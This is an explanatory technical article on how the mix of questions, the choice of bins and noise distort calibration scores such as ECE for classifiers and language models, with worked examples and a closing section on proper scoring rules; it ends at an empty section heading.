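# How Question Mix and Binning Distort Calibration Scores

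## What calibration is and how it becomes one number

Calibration is the agreement between the probabilities a forecaster states and how often the forecast events happen. If a weather service gives a 70% chance of rain on 100 days and it rains on about 70 of them, the service is calibrated at 70%. It is calibrated overall if the same match holds at every probability it uses. Meteorologists and statisticians have worked with the idea for decades. Machine-learning researchers adopted it for classifiers and now apply it to large language models, which can attach a probability to an answer.

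Calibration matters in practice because it helps people know when to rely on a system. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a self-driving car, which should rely more on its other sensors when its obstacle detector has low confidence. This doesn't work if the detector is right only 60% of the time when it reports 90% confidence.

Researchers usually summarize calibration as a single number, most often the expected calibration error (ECE). This number should depend on the system being tested, but it also depends on which questions are in the test and how the evaluator calculates it.

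### Events, answers and where the confidence comes from

Each test case, or item, has a stated probability and an outcome of 0 or 1. In the simplest setting, the probability is for a yes/no event. If a diagnostic system gives 1,000 patients a 0.1 probability of cancer, about 100 of them should have it. In the other common setting, the system answers a question and states its confidence, the probability that its answer is right. The outcome is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, so the math is the same. The two settings differ in what determines the base rate, the share of items whose outcome is 1. In the first it depends on the patients, while in the second it is the system's own accuracy.

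A diagnostic classifier outputs a probability directly, but a language model outputs text, so the evaluator has to choose how to get a confidence from it. The simplest way is to ask the model for one. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions, prompted each model for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) did much the same with 200 four-option questions. It scored each refusal as a random answer at 25% confidence, because dropping refusals would have made models that refuse mostly on hard questions look better.

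A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and an evaluator with access to these probabilities can also use them to measure confidence. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, labelled multiple-choice options with letters and took the probability of each letter. For open questions, they had the model propose an answer, asked it whether that answer was true, and used the probability it assigned to "True". *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) computes the letter-based measure in two ways, as the letter's raw probability and as its share of the total probability on all the answer letters. It warns that neither is the probability of the answer a model reaches after writing out its reasoning.

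An evaluator can also ask the model the same question several times and use the share of samples that agree as its confidence. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) first groups the sampled answers by meaning, so that two wordings of one answer count together. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) combines sampling with stated confidence by taking the majority answer among several samples and averaging the confidences the model stated with it.

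These methods can give very different results. *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability* (2026) tested the open model Qwen2.5-72B on whether one variable directly causes another. On one dataset, its ECE was about 0.001 with stated confidence and 0.95 with token-based confidence, where 1 is the worst possible. These figures come from a single example plot, presumably an extreme one. Kim and Kang (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*. They kept each model's answers, stated confidences and correctness labels fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they read its token probability. The average token confidence was 0.149 after a bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answer. Across 20 pairings of model and dataset, the ECE difference between stated and token confidence averaged 0.304 to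 begin with, and changing the text moved it by 0.287 on average. In 8 of the 20 pairings, the change also switched which method was better calibrated. A calibration score therefore describes a model together with one way of reading its confidence.

### The true calibration error and its estimate

Let X be an item drawn at random, Y its outcome and f(X) the probability stated for it. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019), in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration*, compare f(X) with the actual frequency of outcome 1 among items that get the same stated probability. With absolute differences, the true calibration error is

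E | f(X) − P(Y = 1 | f(X)) |

where P(Y = 1 | f(X)) is that frequency and E is the average over all items. Suppose a system only ever states 0.8 or 0.2. It states 0.8 on 60% of items, and 70% of those have outcome 1. It states 0.2 on the rest, and 25% of those have outcome 1. The true calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

Real systems rarely make it so easy. One that states 0.8137 on some item may never state 0.8137 again, and a single outcome is no frequency. The standard way out is to lump neighbouring probabilities together. In 2015 Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, sorted predictions into ten bins and averaged the gaps, and Guo and colleagues used the same measure for neural networks:

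ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here N is the number of items, n_b the number in bin b, confidence_b the mean stated probability in the bin, and accuracy_b the share of its items with outcome 1. Papers use the name "ECE" inconsistently. Kumar and colleagues use it for the true quantity. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) also defines it that way, then gives the binned sum as an approximation. Reserving "ECE" for the binned estimate is safer, since the estimate and the true quantity can differ a good deal.

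Take ten answers from an imaginary model and three bins of equal width.

| Bin | Stated confidences | Right answers | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share of items | Gap × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 0.05, 0.15 | 0 of 2 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 | 2 of 3 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.17 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 0.80, 0.90, 0.90, 0.95, 0.95 | 3 of 5 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0.15 |

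The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.22, although with bins this small, much of any gap is luck. The model's average confidence is 0.62 and its overall accuracy is 0.50, so it is overconfident by 0.12 on average. ffrench-Constant and colleagues report this signed difference as the "calibration gap". It is smaller than the ECE because underconfidence in the middle bin offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere. Gaps in different bins can't offset each other in the ECE, but the ECE doesn't show whether the model is overconfident or underconfident.

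A reliability diagram shows the ECE calculation as a graph, with confidence on the horizontal axis, accuracy on the vertical axis, and a diagonal where the two are equal. The ten answers give three points: (0.10, 0.00) a little below the diagonal, (0.50, 0.67) above it, and (0.90, 0.60) well below it. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence. The ECE is the average vertical distance to the diagonal, weighted by the number of items in each bin. As Guo and colleagues point out, the diagram doesn't show how many items are in each bin, so a point far from the diagonal may represent only a few. Many researchers therefore print a histogram of the confidences alongside it. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) advises reading the histogram, the diagram and the ECE together, which seems right.

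### Variants

The maximum calibration error is the largest gap in any bin, 0.30 in the example. Guo and colleagues suggest it for high-risk uses, where the worst case matters more than the average. The root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error squares the gaps, averages them with the same weights and takes the square root, which gives about 0.24 here. Squaring gives large gaps more weight, and on the same bins the RMS error is never lower than the ECE. Kadavath and colleagues consider the RMS version better motivated in theory but less widely used. It has since become more common. Phan and colleagues report it, as does *TCSAlgBench* (2026), a benchmark of research-level proofs in theoretical computer science. These figures are not directly comparable with another benchmark's ECE, because the two measures are different quantities. The abbreviation "MCE" is also ambiguous, since Guo and colleagues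 use it for the maximum error and Kumar and colleagues for a per-class error.

When there are more than two possible answers, most of these measures use only the one the system ranked highest. *Evaluating model calibration in classification* (Vaicenavicius, Widmann and colleagues, 2019) describes two image classifiers that both give "no creature" a probability of 0.9. One gives the remaining 0.1 to "person" and the other gives it to "animal". Top-answer calibration treats the two outputs as identical, although a car's software should treat them differently. Per-class calibration requires the probabilities for "person", "animal" and "no creature" each to match how often that class occurs.

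### Accuracy and discrimination are different things

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. Discrimination is how well the stated probabilities separate items with outcome 1 from items with outcome 0. Its usual measure is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve): the chance that a randomly picked right answer carries a higher confidence than a randomly picked wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect separation. It is easy to build systems that do well on one of the three properties and badly on the other two. Here are three, each answering ten questions, with the calibration error taken separately at each stated confidence:

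| System | Right answers | Stated confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 of 10 | 0.60 on everything | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.5 |
| B | 3 of 10 | 0.30 on everything | 0.30 | 0.00 | 0.5 |
| C | 3 of 10 | 0.90 when right, 0.80 when wrong | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1.0 |

System B is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which answers to check. System C's confidence is ideal for this, because a cut-off at 0.85 removes every error. But anyone who took its "80%" literally would be wrong every time.

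In a simulation by Naeini and colleagues, one classifier had an ECE of 0.14 despite an accuracy of 0.99 and a discrimination score of 1.00. Calibrated systems, meanwhile, can be uninformative. Vaicenavicius and colleagues prove that there are many calibrated systems, because a system is calibrated if it sorts items into groups by any rule and states each group's true frequency for every item in it. With a single group, the system states the base rate every time and gives no information about individual items. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) describes a version of this that evaluators will meet in practice, in which a uniformly confident model gets a deceptively low ECE when accuracy is high. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an extreme example, in which a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has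 a calibration error of zero. If a model always states 0% but is always right, its error is 100%.

Whether accuracy and calibration go together in practice is less clear. Kadavath and colleagues found no noticeable correlation between them across the tasks in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, though they also found that larger models were better calibrated. ffrench-Constant and colleagues emphasize that their most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, was not their best calibrated one. This is weak evidence, because they ranked calibration by the Brier score, the mean squared difference between stated probability and outcome, which also rewards discrimination, and the top two models both scored 0.103. Stronger evidence is that five of their fifteen models did worse than random guessing at a constant 25% confidence, several of them despite reasonable accuracy.

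### What the number belongs to

The E in the true calibration error is an average over items, so the error depends on which items are included. Say a model states 0.9 on easy questions and gets 90% of them right, and states 0.8 on hard questions and gets 50% right. On a test with equal numbers of each, its true calibration error is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15. If one question in ten is hard, the error is 0.03, and if all of them are, it is 0.30. The same model gets different errors because the item mixture, the proportions in which different kinds of item appear, has changed. Most papers leave the mixture implicit in the notation. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) instead defines calibration error under an explicit target distribution and reweights the observed cases to match.

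*Humanity's Last Exam* accepted contributors' questions for human review only if leading models failed them. More than 70,000 logged attempts yielded about 13,000 such questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o got 2.7% of the final set right, with an RMS calibration error of 89%. Phan and colleagues say that the low accuracy is partly by design. The high calibration error must be too, because removing questions the models get right lowers their accuracy without making them less confident. The 89% describes GPT-4o on questions selected because models like it failed them, so it is not a good estimate of calibration error in everyday use.

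The ECE depends on the estimation method as well as the mixture of questions. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of predictions into ten bins; ffrench-Constant and colleagues use ten bins of equal width; *AugMix* (2019), a paper on image classifiers, puts 100 predictions in each bin. The same answers with the same confidences can score differently under each scheme. A published calibration score can therefore mislead in two ways. The estimate may miss the true calibration error for the items tested, which a better estimator and more data can fix. The items tested may also differ from the ones the reader cares about, a problem that more data of the same kind will not fix.

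## How the number and placement of bins change the result

Binning distorts the ECE in two opposite ways. Inside a bin, overconfidence on some items cancels underconfidence on others, which makes the ECE too low. But when a bin holds few items, its accuracy differs from its confidence by chance, even if the system is perfectly calibrated, and this makes the ECE too high. Adding bins reduces the first error but increases the second, so no single number of bins is right for every test.

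### Gaps that cancel inside a bin

Suppose a system states a confidence of 0.82 on half of the items in the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, and 0.88 on the other half. It is right 92% of the time when it states 0.82 and 78% of the time when it states 0.88, so its confidence is off by 0.10 at both levels. But the bin's mean confidence and accuracy are both 0.85, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE. More data wouldn't help, because the two gaps would still cancel.

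Kumar and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the binned error is never larger than the true calibration error, whatever the bins. This is because the size of an average can't exceed the average of the sizes. For example, gaps of +0.10 and −0.10 average to 0, while their sizes average to 0.10. They also show that for any set of bins, and any system whose confidence varies continuously from 0 to 1, some population of items gives a binned error of 0 and a true error of at least 0.49. Suppose all the stated probabilities are very close to 0.5 and fall in one bin, and the event always happens at half of these values and never at the other half. Every statement is off by about 0.5, but the binned error is about 0 because the event happens about half the time across the whole bin.

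Real systems are unlikely to zigzag like that, but milder cancellation could be common. Kumar and colleagues looked for it in an image classifier tested on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They recalibrated the classifier, which means adjusting its stated probabilities after training, and then measured its calibration error on 25,000 images. The error appeared to be about 0.02 with 15 bins and at least twice as high with finer bins. They conclude that earlier papers understated the errors of their models. That is probably right, but finer bins also add sampling noise, which raises the score, so some of the increase may be noise.

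Errors can also cancel between groups of items that get the same stated probability, such as easy and hard questions. Finer bins can't reveal this cancellation, because items with the same stated probability always fall in the same bin.

### Noise that never cancels

Now take a perfectly calibrated system that states the probability p on all n_b items in a bin. Over many repeated tests, the share of these items with outcome 1 averages p. In any one test it lands a little above or below, with a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/n_b), the usual formula for a proportion. Because the ECE averages absolute gaps, every miss adds to the total. For a normal distribution centred on zero, the mean absolute value is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation. The expected gap in the bin is therefore about

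√( 2p(1 − p) / (π n_b) )

although the true gap is zero. With 200 items in ten bins of 20, this comes to 0.089 if accuracy is 0.5 and 0.054 if it is 0.9. (The exact binomial values are 0.088 and 0.051, so the approximation is good even for 20 items.) The noise shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so it takes 100 times the data to make it ten times smaller:

| Items, in ten equal bins | Accuracy 0.5 | Accuracy 0.7 | Accuracy 0.9 |
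|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0.089 | 0.082 | 0.054 |
| 2,000 | 0.028 | 0.026 | 0.017 |
| 20,000 | 0.009 | 0.008 | 0.005 |

A perfectly calibrated system would get these scores on average. This matters for a benchmark like that of ffrench-Constant and colleagues, which has 200 questions in ten equal-width bins. Questions don't spread evenly across such bins, which lowers the noise somewhat, but a perfectly calibrated model could still get an ECE of several hundredths. The researchers warn that their results are sensitive to the number of bins, and they also report a smoothed measure that doesn't use fixed bins.

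For the same data, noise grows with the square root of the number of bins. With 200 items and an accuracy of 0.5, going from ten bins of 20 items to twenty bins of 10 raises the noise from 0.089 to 0.126.

The noise also inflates the measured gap more for well-calibrated systems than for poorly calibrated ones. With the same 20 items and accuracy of 0.5, an overconfident system with a true gap of 0.10 has an average measured gap of about 0.12, while one with a true gap of 0.30 has an average measured gap of 0.30. Chance raises the measured gap in some tests and lowers it in others, which balances out when the true gap is large, but when the true gap is zero, chance can only raise it. Small test sets therefore make excellent and decent calibration look much more alike than they are.

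### Harder questions produce more noise

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5. Suppose a perfectly calibrated system gets 90% of 200 easy questions right and 50% of 200 harder ones. Its expected ECE rises from 0.054 on the easy questions to 0.089 on the harder ones, even though its true calibration error is zero on both. On 200 questions so hard that it gets only 10% right, the expected ECE is 0.054 again. So if two models are tested with the same number of items and the same bins, the one with accuracy closer to 50% tends to get a worse score for reasons unrelated to calibration.

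Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, compared 180 image classifiers to learn whether more accurate models are better or worse calibrated. In one family of models, the answer depended on the number of bins. These models differed in size and amount of training, and all had been recalibrated by temperature scaling, which makes every confidence more or less extreme by one common factor. Their ECE and error rate fell close to a straight line, but whether the line sloped upward or downward changed with the number of bins. More bins mean more noise, and the noise is greater for the less accurate models, so enough bins will make the accurate ones look better calibrated.

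To explain this, they worked out the noise exactly for the version of the measure that squares the gaps. The expected excess is

(1/N) Σ_b [ α_b(1 − α_b)(1 − 2δ_b) + v_b ]

where N is the number of items, α_b is the accuracy in bin b, v_b is the variance of the confidences in the bin, and δ_b is how much higher the average confidence is on right answers than on wrong ones. The first part is the familiar p(1 − p). The factor after it gets smaller when confidence separates right answers from wrong ones within the bin, because confidence and outcome then move together. Minderer and colleagues argue that more accurate models benefit twice, from a smaller α(1 − α) and from better separation.

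Their main results use 100 bins of 400 images each. With those settings, a perfectly calibrated classifier with 80% accuracy could get an ECE of up to 0.016, according to the formula in the previous section. Three versions of one of their models scored between 0.018 and 0.019 after temperature scaling. Much of that may be noise, and small differences between models at this level mean little.

### How many bins to use

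A test needs enough bins to prevent cancellation and few enough to keep the noise down. Futami and Fujisawa (2024), in *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error*, put the two errors into one formula. For B bins of equal width and N test items, they prove that the expected distance between the ECE and the true calibration error is at most

(1 + L)/B + √(2B ln 2 / N)

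where L is a limit on how steeply the actual frequency can change as the stated probability changes. The first term covers cancellation and shrinks with more bins. The second covers noise and grows. The sum is smallest when B grows in proportion to the cube root of N, and the remaining error then shrinks in proportion to 1 over the cube root of N. Getting ten times closer to the truth therefore takes a thousand times as many items. The same rates hold for equal-mass bins.

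The formula indicates how the number of bins should grow, but it is unreliable for choosing a specific number. With L = 1 and 1,000 items, the best B is about 23, but the bound on the error is 0.27, which is larger than most reported ECEs. L is also unknown in practice, and Kumar and colleagues point out that nobody can verify this kind of smoothness from data. The proof also assumes that confidences vary continuously, which is false for a language model that answers in round numbers.

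*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) sets the number of bins with a simpler rule, Sturges' rule, which adds 1 to the base-2 logarithm of the number of items and rounds up. For the paper's 1,000 items, that gives 11 bins, close to the 10 given by the cube root. But Sturges' rule grows much more slowly. For a million items it gives 21 bins, while the cube root gives 100, so on very large tests it leaves more room for cancellation than necessary.

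### Testing the estimators where the truth is known

On real data nobody knows the true calibration error, so the ECE can't be checked against it. Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2022), in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, used simulation to get around this. They took the published outputs of ten image classifiers and fitted two smooth curves to each, one for how often the classifier stated each confidence and one for how accurate it was at each confidence. From these curves they calculated the true error and generated 1,000 artificial test sets of a given size. They then computed the ECE on each set and compared the average with the true error. They used the root-mean-square version of the error throughout.

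One simulation of perfect calibration kept realistic confidences and set accuracy equal to confidence everywhere. With 15 equal-width bins, the measured error was well above zero on average for 200 items, and could still be 2 percentage points too high for 5,000. A short calculation using squared gaps gives similar results. If a bin has accuracy p and holds n_b of the N items, sampling noise gives it an expected squared gap of p(1 − p)/n_b. The bin's weight is n_b/N, so it adds p(1 − p)/N to the expected squared error. If confidences are spread evenly from 0 to 1, p(1 − p) averages about 1/6. With 15 bins, the root-mean-square error is then √(15/30,000), or about 0.022, for 5,000 items and about 0.11 for 200.

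The simulations also showed that, with 200 items, a measured error of 12% could come from a true error of either 5% or 8%, depending on how the confidences were distributed.

#### Equal-width and equal-mass bins

Roelofs and colleagues found that equal-mass bins gave less bias than equal-width bins for every binned estimator they tried, although equal-width bins were more common. The advantage was largest where confidences were most skewed. In the fitted curve for one classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small images, the average confidence is about 0.98. Nearly all items therefore fall in the top equal-width bin, where gaps between confidence and accuracy can cancel, and the few others are scattered across the rest.

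Sparse bins distort the score out of proportion to the few items they hold. Because n_b cancels in the calculation above, a bin adds p(1 − p)/N whether it holds three items or three thousand. Sparse bins also tend to lie in the middle of the scale, where p(1 − p) is large. Equal-mass bins avoid this problem because most of them lie near the top, where the system is nearly always right and the noise is small.

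#### Subtracting the noise

Since the size of the noise is predictable, an evaluator can estimate it and take it away. Meteorologists proposed this correction in 2012, and Kumar and colleagues brought it to machine learning. For squared gaps, the debiased estimator is

Σ_b (n_b/N) × [ (confidence_b − accuracy_b)² − accuracy_b(1 − accuracy_b)/(n_b − 1) ]

Suppose a system states 0.9 confidence on 20 items and gets 16 right. The squared gap is 0.0100 and the correction is 0.8 × 0.2/19 = 0.0084, which leaves 0.0016, so most of the apparent overconfidence is no more than chance would produce. With 17 right, the result is −0.0042. Both a single bin and the total can therefore be negative. That is odd for an error measure, but it allows the estimator to average zero for a perfectly calibrated system. The estimator is undefined for a bin with one item, because the correction divides by n_b − 1,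 which is then zero.

Kumar and colleagues prove that the correction reduces the number of items needed. For a system that states B different values, estimating the squared error to within half of its true size takes a number of items roughly proportional to B with the ordinary estimator, and to √B with the debiased one. Going from 10 values to 1,000 therefore multiplies the items needed by about 100 for the ordinary estimator and about 10 for the debiased one. In their test on CIFAR-10, the debiased estimates were much closer to the value measured on the full data, especially with many bins or few items. They also suggest a correction for ordinary absolute gaps, but don't prove that it works. Neither correction accounts for gaps that cancel inside a bin.

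#### Letting the data choose the number of bins

Roelofs and colleagues propose another estimator, the monotonic sweep. It assumes that accuracy should never fall as confidence rises, so any dip between neighbouring bins must be noise. The evaluator starts with two equal-mass bins and keeps adding one until a dip appears, then goes back one step. Suppose 240 answers give accuracies of 0.40 and 0.80 with two bins, then 0.30, 0.69 and 0.81 with three, and 0.30, 0.50, 0.85 and 0.75 with four. Accuracy drops from 0.85 to 0.75 with four bins, so the evaluator computes the ECE with three.

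On the curves fitted to real classifiers, the sweep had the lowest bias overall, about a third less than the debiased estimator. The debiased estimator did better for perfectly calibrated systems, where four bins or fewer are best and the sweep tends to choose more. Both beat the standard ECE when used with equal-mass bins. The choice between them depends on how well calibrated the evaluator expects the system to be, though Roelofs and colleagues say the distinction is to some degree a minor one.

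The comparison favours the sweep in one respect. The sweep assumes that accuracy rises steadily with confidence, and all the accuracy curves they fitted do, so the assumption was true in every simulation. They argue that it should also hold for classifiers trained to give the right labels a high probability, and they may well be right. It is less safe for a language model that writes its confidence as a number. If a model uses 100% as a default and is right less often there than at 95%, its accuracy really does fall as its confidence rises. The sweep would then stop adding bins early, and its few wide bins would hide the drop. Moore and colleagues use the sweep for all their language-model measurements, so their results depend on this assumption.

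#### What the bias does to decisions

Evaluators often use the ECE to choose between recalibration methods. Roelofs and colleagues tested this with their ten classifiers and three methods: temperature scaling, histogram binning (which replaces each confidence with the observed accuracy of its bin) and isotonic regression (which fits a rising staircase). They counted how often each estimator picked the method that was best according to the fitted curves. The standard ECE did so for 3 of the 10 classifiers and the sweep for 7. Picking at random would succeed for about 3.3 of the 10, so the standard ECE did no better than chance. This is a bad result for the standard ECE, although ten classifiers is a small sample and the best method was again determined by fitted curves that suit the sweep.

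In the same study, detecting a true calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 items when confidences were spread evenly and the test allowed a 5% false alarm rate. With fewer than 500 items, only errors above 10% were reliably detectable. Many language-model benchmarks have fewer than 10,000 items, and some have fewer than 500.

### Language models that state only a few values

Most of this theory comes from image classifiers, whose confidences can take any value. Language models asked for a number from 0 to 100 tend to repeat a few numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) collected stated confidences from six models on general knowledge, arithmetic and common misconceptions. Each model used only 15 to 28 of the 101 possible numbers, and its three most common made up 78% to 92% of its answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro stated exactly 100 on 68% of questions and was right on 79% of those.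 GPT-5.2's most common answer was 95, stated on 42% of questions.

When answers cluster like this, moving a bin edge slightly can put a large share of them in a different bin. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the ECE of GPT-5.2 was 0.082 with 10 bins, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20. The ECE of LLaMA-4-Maverick rose from 0.115 with 10 bins to 0.145 with 20. Dai and Wang describe the change between 10 and 20 bins as up to about 13%, but the GPT-5.2 values in their table differ by 24%.

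The number of bins can change the ECE even when the model's answers stay the same. In an invented example, a model states 95% confidence on 40% of its answers and gets 97% of those right, and states 100% on another 30% and gets 93% of those right. With ten equal-width bins, both values fall in the top bin, where the underconfidence at 95% offsets part of the overconfidence at 100%, and together they add 0.013 to the ECE. With twenty bins, they fall in different bins and add 0.029.

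Values exactly on the edge between two bins are also a problem, because they can reasonably go into either one. Kumar and colleagues, like Futami and Fujisawa, put them in the lower bin, but researchers seldom report which rule they use. LLaMA-4-Maverick's stated confidence was exactly 90 on 36% of questions, so the rule determines whether all those answers go into the top bin or the one below.

Equal-mass bins, the better choice for image classifiers, cause problems when many answers have the same confidence. If a model gives 95% confidence on 420 of 1,000 answers and each bin should hold 100, the evaluator has to split the tied answers or accept unequal bins. Splitting them adds noise without any benefit. If the model is right 95% of the time on such answers, splitting the 420 into four groups raises the expected gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.008 to 0.017. If the file lists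 questions by topic, the groups will also differ by topic, and the ECE will partly depend on the order of the file. Keeping tied answers together avoids both problems but leaves fewer, larger bins.

Dai and Wang found that switching from ten equal-width to ten equal-mass bins lowered the ECE of GPT-5.2 from 0.082 to 0.051 and that of LLaMA-4-Maverick from 0.115 to 0.078. This may be because low confidences are rare, so the lowest equal-mass bin must cover most of the scale to fill up, and overconfidence and underconfidence within it can cancel out. When the models gave their confidence on a scale from 0 to 20 instead, the ECEs from the two kinds of bins differed by less than 0.01. Dai and Wang recommend using that scale and looking at the distribution of confidences before interpreting any calibration score.

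For models that use so few values, a simpler option is to drop the bins and treat each stated probability as its own group. Every item in a group then has the same stated probability, so binning can't make errors cancel out, and there are no bin edges to choose. Results for rare values will still be noisy, so a correction for noise is still worthwhile.

#### Ties affect other measures too

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, found the same clustering in text classification. When Qwen3-32B classified film reviews as positive or negative, it used eight different confidence values and gave exactly 95% for more than half of its answers. They studied how this clustering affects the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accuracy improves as a system declines to answer the items it is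 least confident about. The area under the curve serves as a score.

Eight values allow only a few cut-offs. On the film reviews, rejecting 23.6% of answers gave an accuracy of 97.9%, and the next available cut-off rejected 39.7% and gave 98.7%. To compute an area, the evaluator has to decide how to connect the points. Many researchers draw straight lines, but Merdjanovska and colleagues argue for steps because the intermediate points don't exist. Measuring confidence by how many of four sampled answers agree came first of five methods with straight lines, at 0.808, and last with steps, at 0.683.

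The step is arguably too strict, because an evaluator can reject some of the tied answers at random. Based on the reported counts, randomly rejecting about twenty of the answers tied at the next value would bring expected accuracy to 98% with roughly 26% of answers rejected. But the straight line is clearly wrong at the far end of the curve. Accuracy is set to 1 by convention when the system rejects everything, so the line climbs towards 1 after the last real cut-off. Rejecting the most confident answers at random would instead leave expected accuracy flat. The straight line therefore inflates the score most for methods that give a large share of answers the top value.

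Their remedy for ties is to use the probabilities the model assigns to each digit as it writes its confidence. If it gives the tens digit a 70% chance of being 9 and a 30% chance of being 8, and the units digit an 80% chance of being 5 and a 20% chance of being 0, the confidence becomes 87 + 4 = 91 instead of 95. This method requires access to token probabilities and treats the two digits as independent, which is only approximately true. On their four datasets, it increased the number of distinct confidence values from at most 12 to at least 630. The extra values made it easier to choose a cut-off and raised the area under the stepwise curve from 0.713 to 0.736, but they barely improved calibration, with the ECE falling from 0.235 to 0.234.

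### When conclusions survive a change of bins

Changing the number of bins often affects rankings less than it affects the scores themselves. Dai and Wang found that the 0–20 confidence scale had the lowest ECE, followed by 0–50 and then 0–100, whether they used 10, 15 or 20 bins. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* reports that its qualitative conclusions stay the same under other rules for choosing the number of bins, provided there are at least 500 items.

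*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) gives the numbers for such a check. It compares the original confidences of a model called Laya with two recalibrated versions, on 1,065 items divided into groups, and averages the ECE over the groups:

| Bins | Original | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 equal-width | 0.133 | 0.096 | 0.065 |
| 10 equal-width | 0.143 | 0.108 | 0.073 |
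| 15 equal-width | 0.149 | 0.111 | 0.085 |
| 20 equal-width | 0.156 | 0.116 | 0.090 |
| 10 equal-mass | 0.141 | 0.105 | 0.091 |

The order is the same in every row, and recalibration clearly helped, but how much it helped is less certain. Temperature scaling cut the ECE by 51% with five equal-width bins and by 35% with ten equal-mass bins. Going from 5 to 20 bins raised the original score by 17% and the temperature-scaled score by 38%, as expected if noise makes up a larger share of a low score than of a high one.

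Minderer and colleagues found that some of their models changed rank when they switched to another version of the ECE. They therefore considered accuracy and calibration together, identifying the models that were "Pareto-optimal", meaning that no other model was both more accurate and better calibrated. This set rarely changed, because the models that swapped places on ECE usually differed clearly in accuracy. The approach is less useful when two models are equally accurate, or when the question is about calibration alone.

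Two methods can also keep the same ranking when the number of bins changes, even if the difference between them is too small to be meaningful. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares stated confidence with an internal probe, which reads confidence from a model's internal activity, on the same 842 questions. With 15 bins, stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037 and the probe 0.050. With 10 bins, they had ECEs of 0.033 and 0.034. Stated confidence scored better both times, but its lead shrank from 0.0134 to 0.0012. The models got 28% of the questions right. At that accuracy, and with evenly filled bins, a perfectly calibrated method would be expected to score about 0.048 with 15 bins and 0.039 with 10 from noise alone. The study's bins have equal width and don't fill evenly, so the real noise is lower, but it is still too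 large to tell from these ECEs which method is better calibrated.

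## Proper scoring rules and what they repair

Better bins and noise corrections bring the ECE closer to the true calibration error, but that error is zero even for an uninformative system that always states the base rate. Proper scoring rules compare each stated probability with its own outcome, so they need no bins. Strictly proper rules also fix the base-rate problem, because a forecaster gets its best expected score only by stating the true probability of each event.

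### What makes a score proper

A scoring rule assigns a number to a stated probability p and an outcome y, and here a lower number is better. Suppose the event's true probability is q. The rule is proper if no value of p gives a better expected score than p = q, and strictly proper if every other value gives a worse one.

The Brier score of a single item is (p − y)². The outcome is 1 with probability q and 0 otherwise, so the expected score is

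q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term doesn't depend on what the forecaster states, and the first is zero only when p = q. The Brier score is therefore strictly proper.

Some scores that look just as sensible fail this test. One is the absolute difference |p − y|. If q is 0.7, its expected value is 0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p, or 0.7 − 0.4p, which falls until p reaches 1. The forecaster therefore does better by exaggerating, since an honest 70% has an expected score of 0.42 and a false 100% has one of 0.30. Under the Brier score, the expected scores are 0.21 and 0.30, so the honest forecast does better.

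The other common choice is the log score, which is −ln p if the event happens and −ln(1 − p) if it doesn't. Its expected value is −q ln p − (1 − q) ln(1 − p). The slope with respect to p is (p − q)/(p(1 − p)), which is negative when p is below q and positive when p is above it. The minimum is therefore at p = q, so the log score is strictly proper too. Machine-learning researchers call it log loss, negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, and they usually train classifiers by minimizing it.

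The log score penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily than the Brier score does. If a forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and it doesn't happen, the Brier score is 0.81 and the log score is 2.30. At 99%, they are 0.98 and 4.61. At 100%, the Brier score is 1 and the log score is infinite, so one such mistake makes the average log score infinite, however many items it covers.

### From rain forecasts to a general theory

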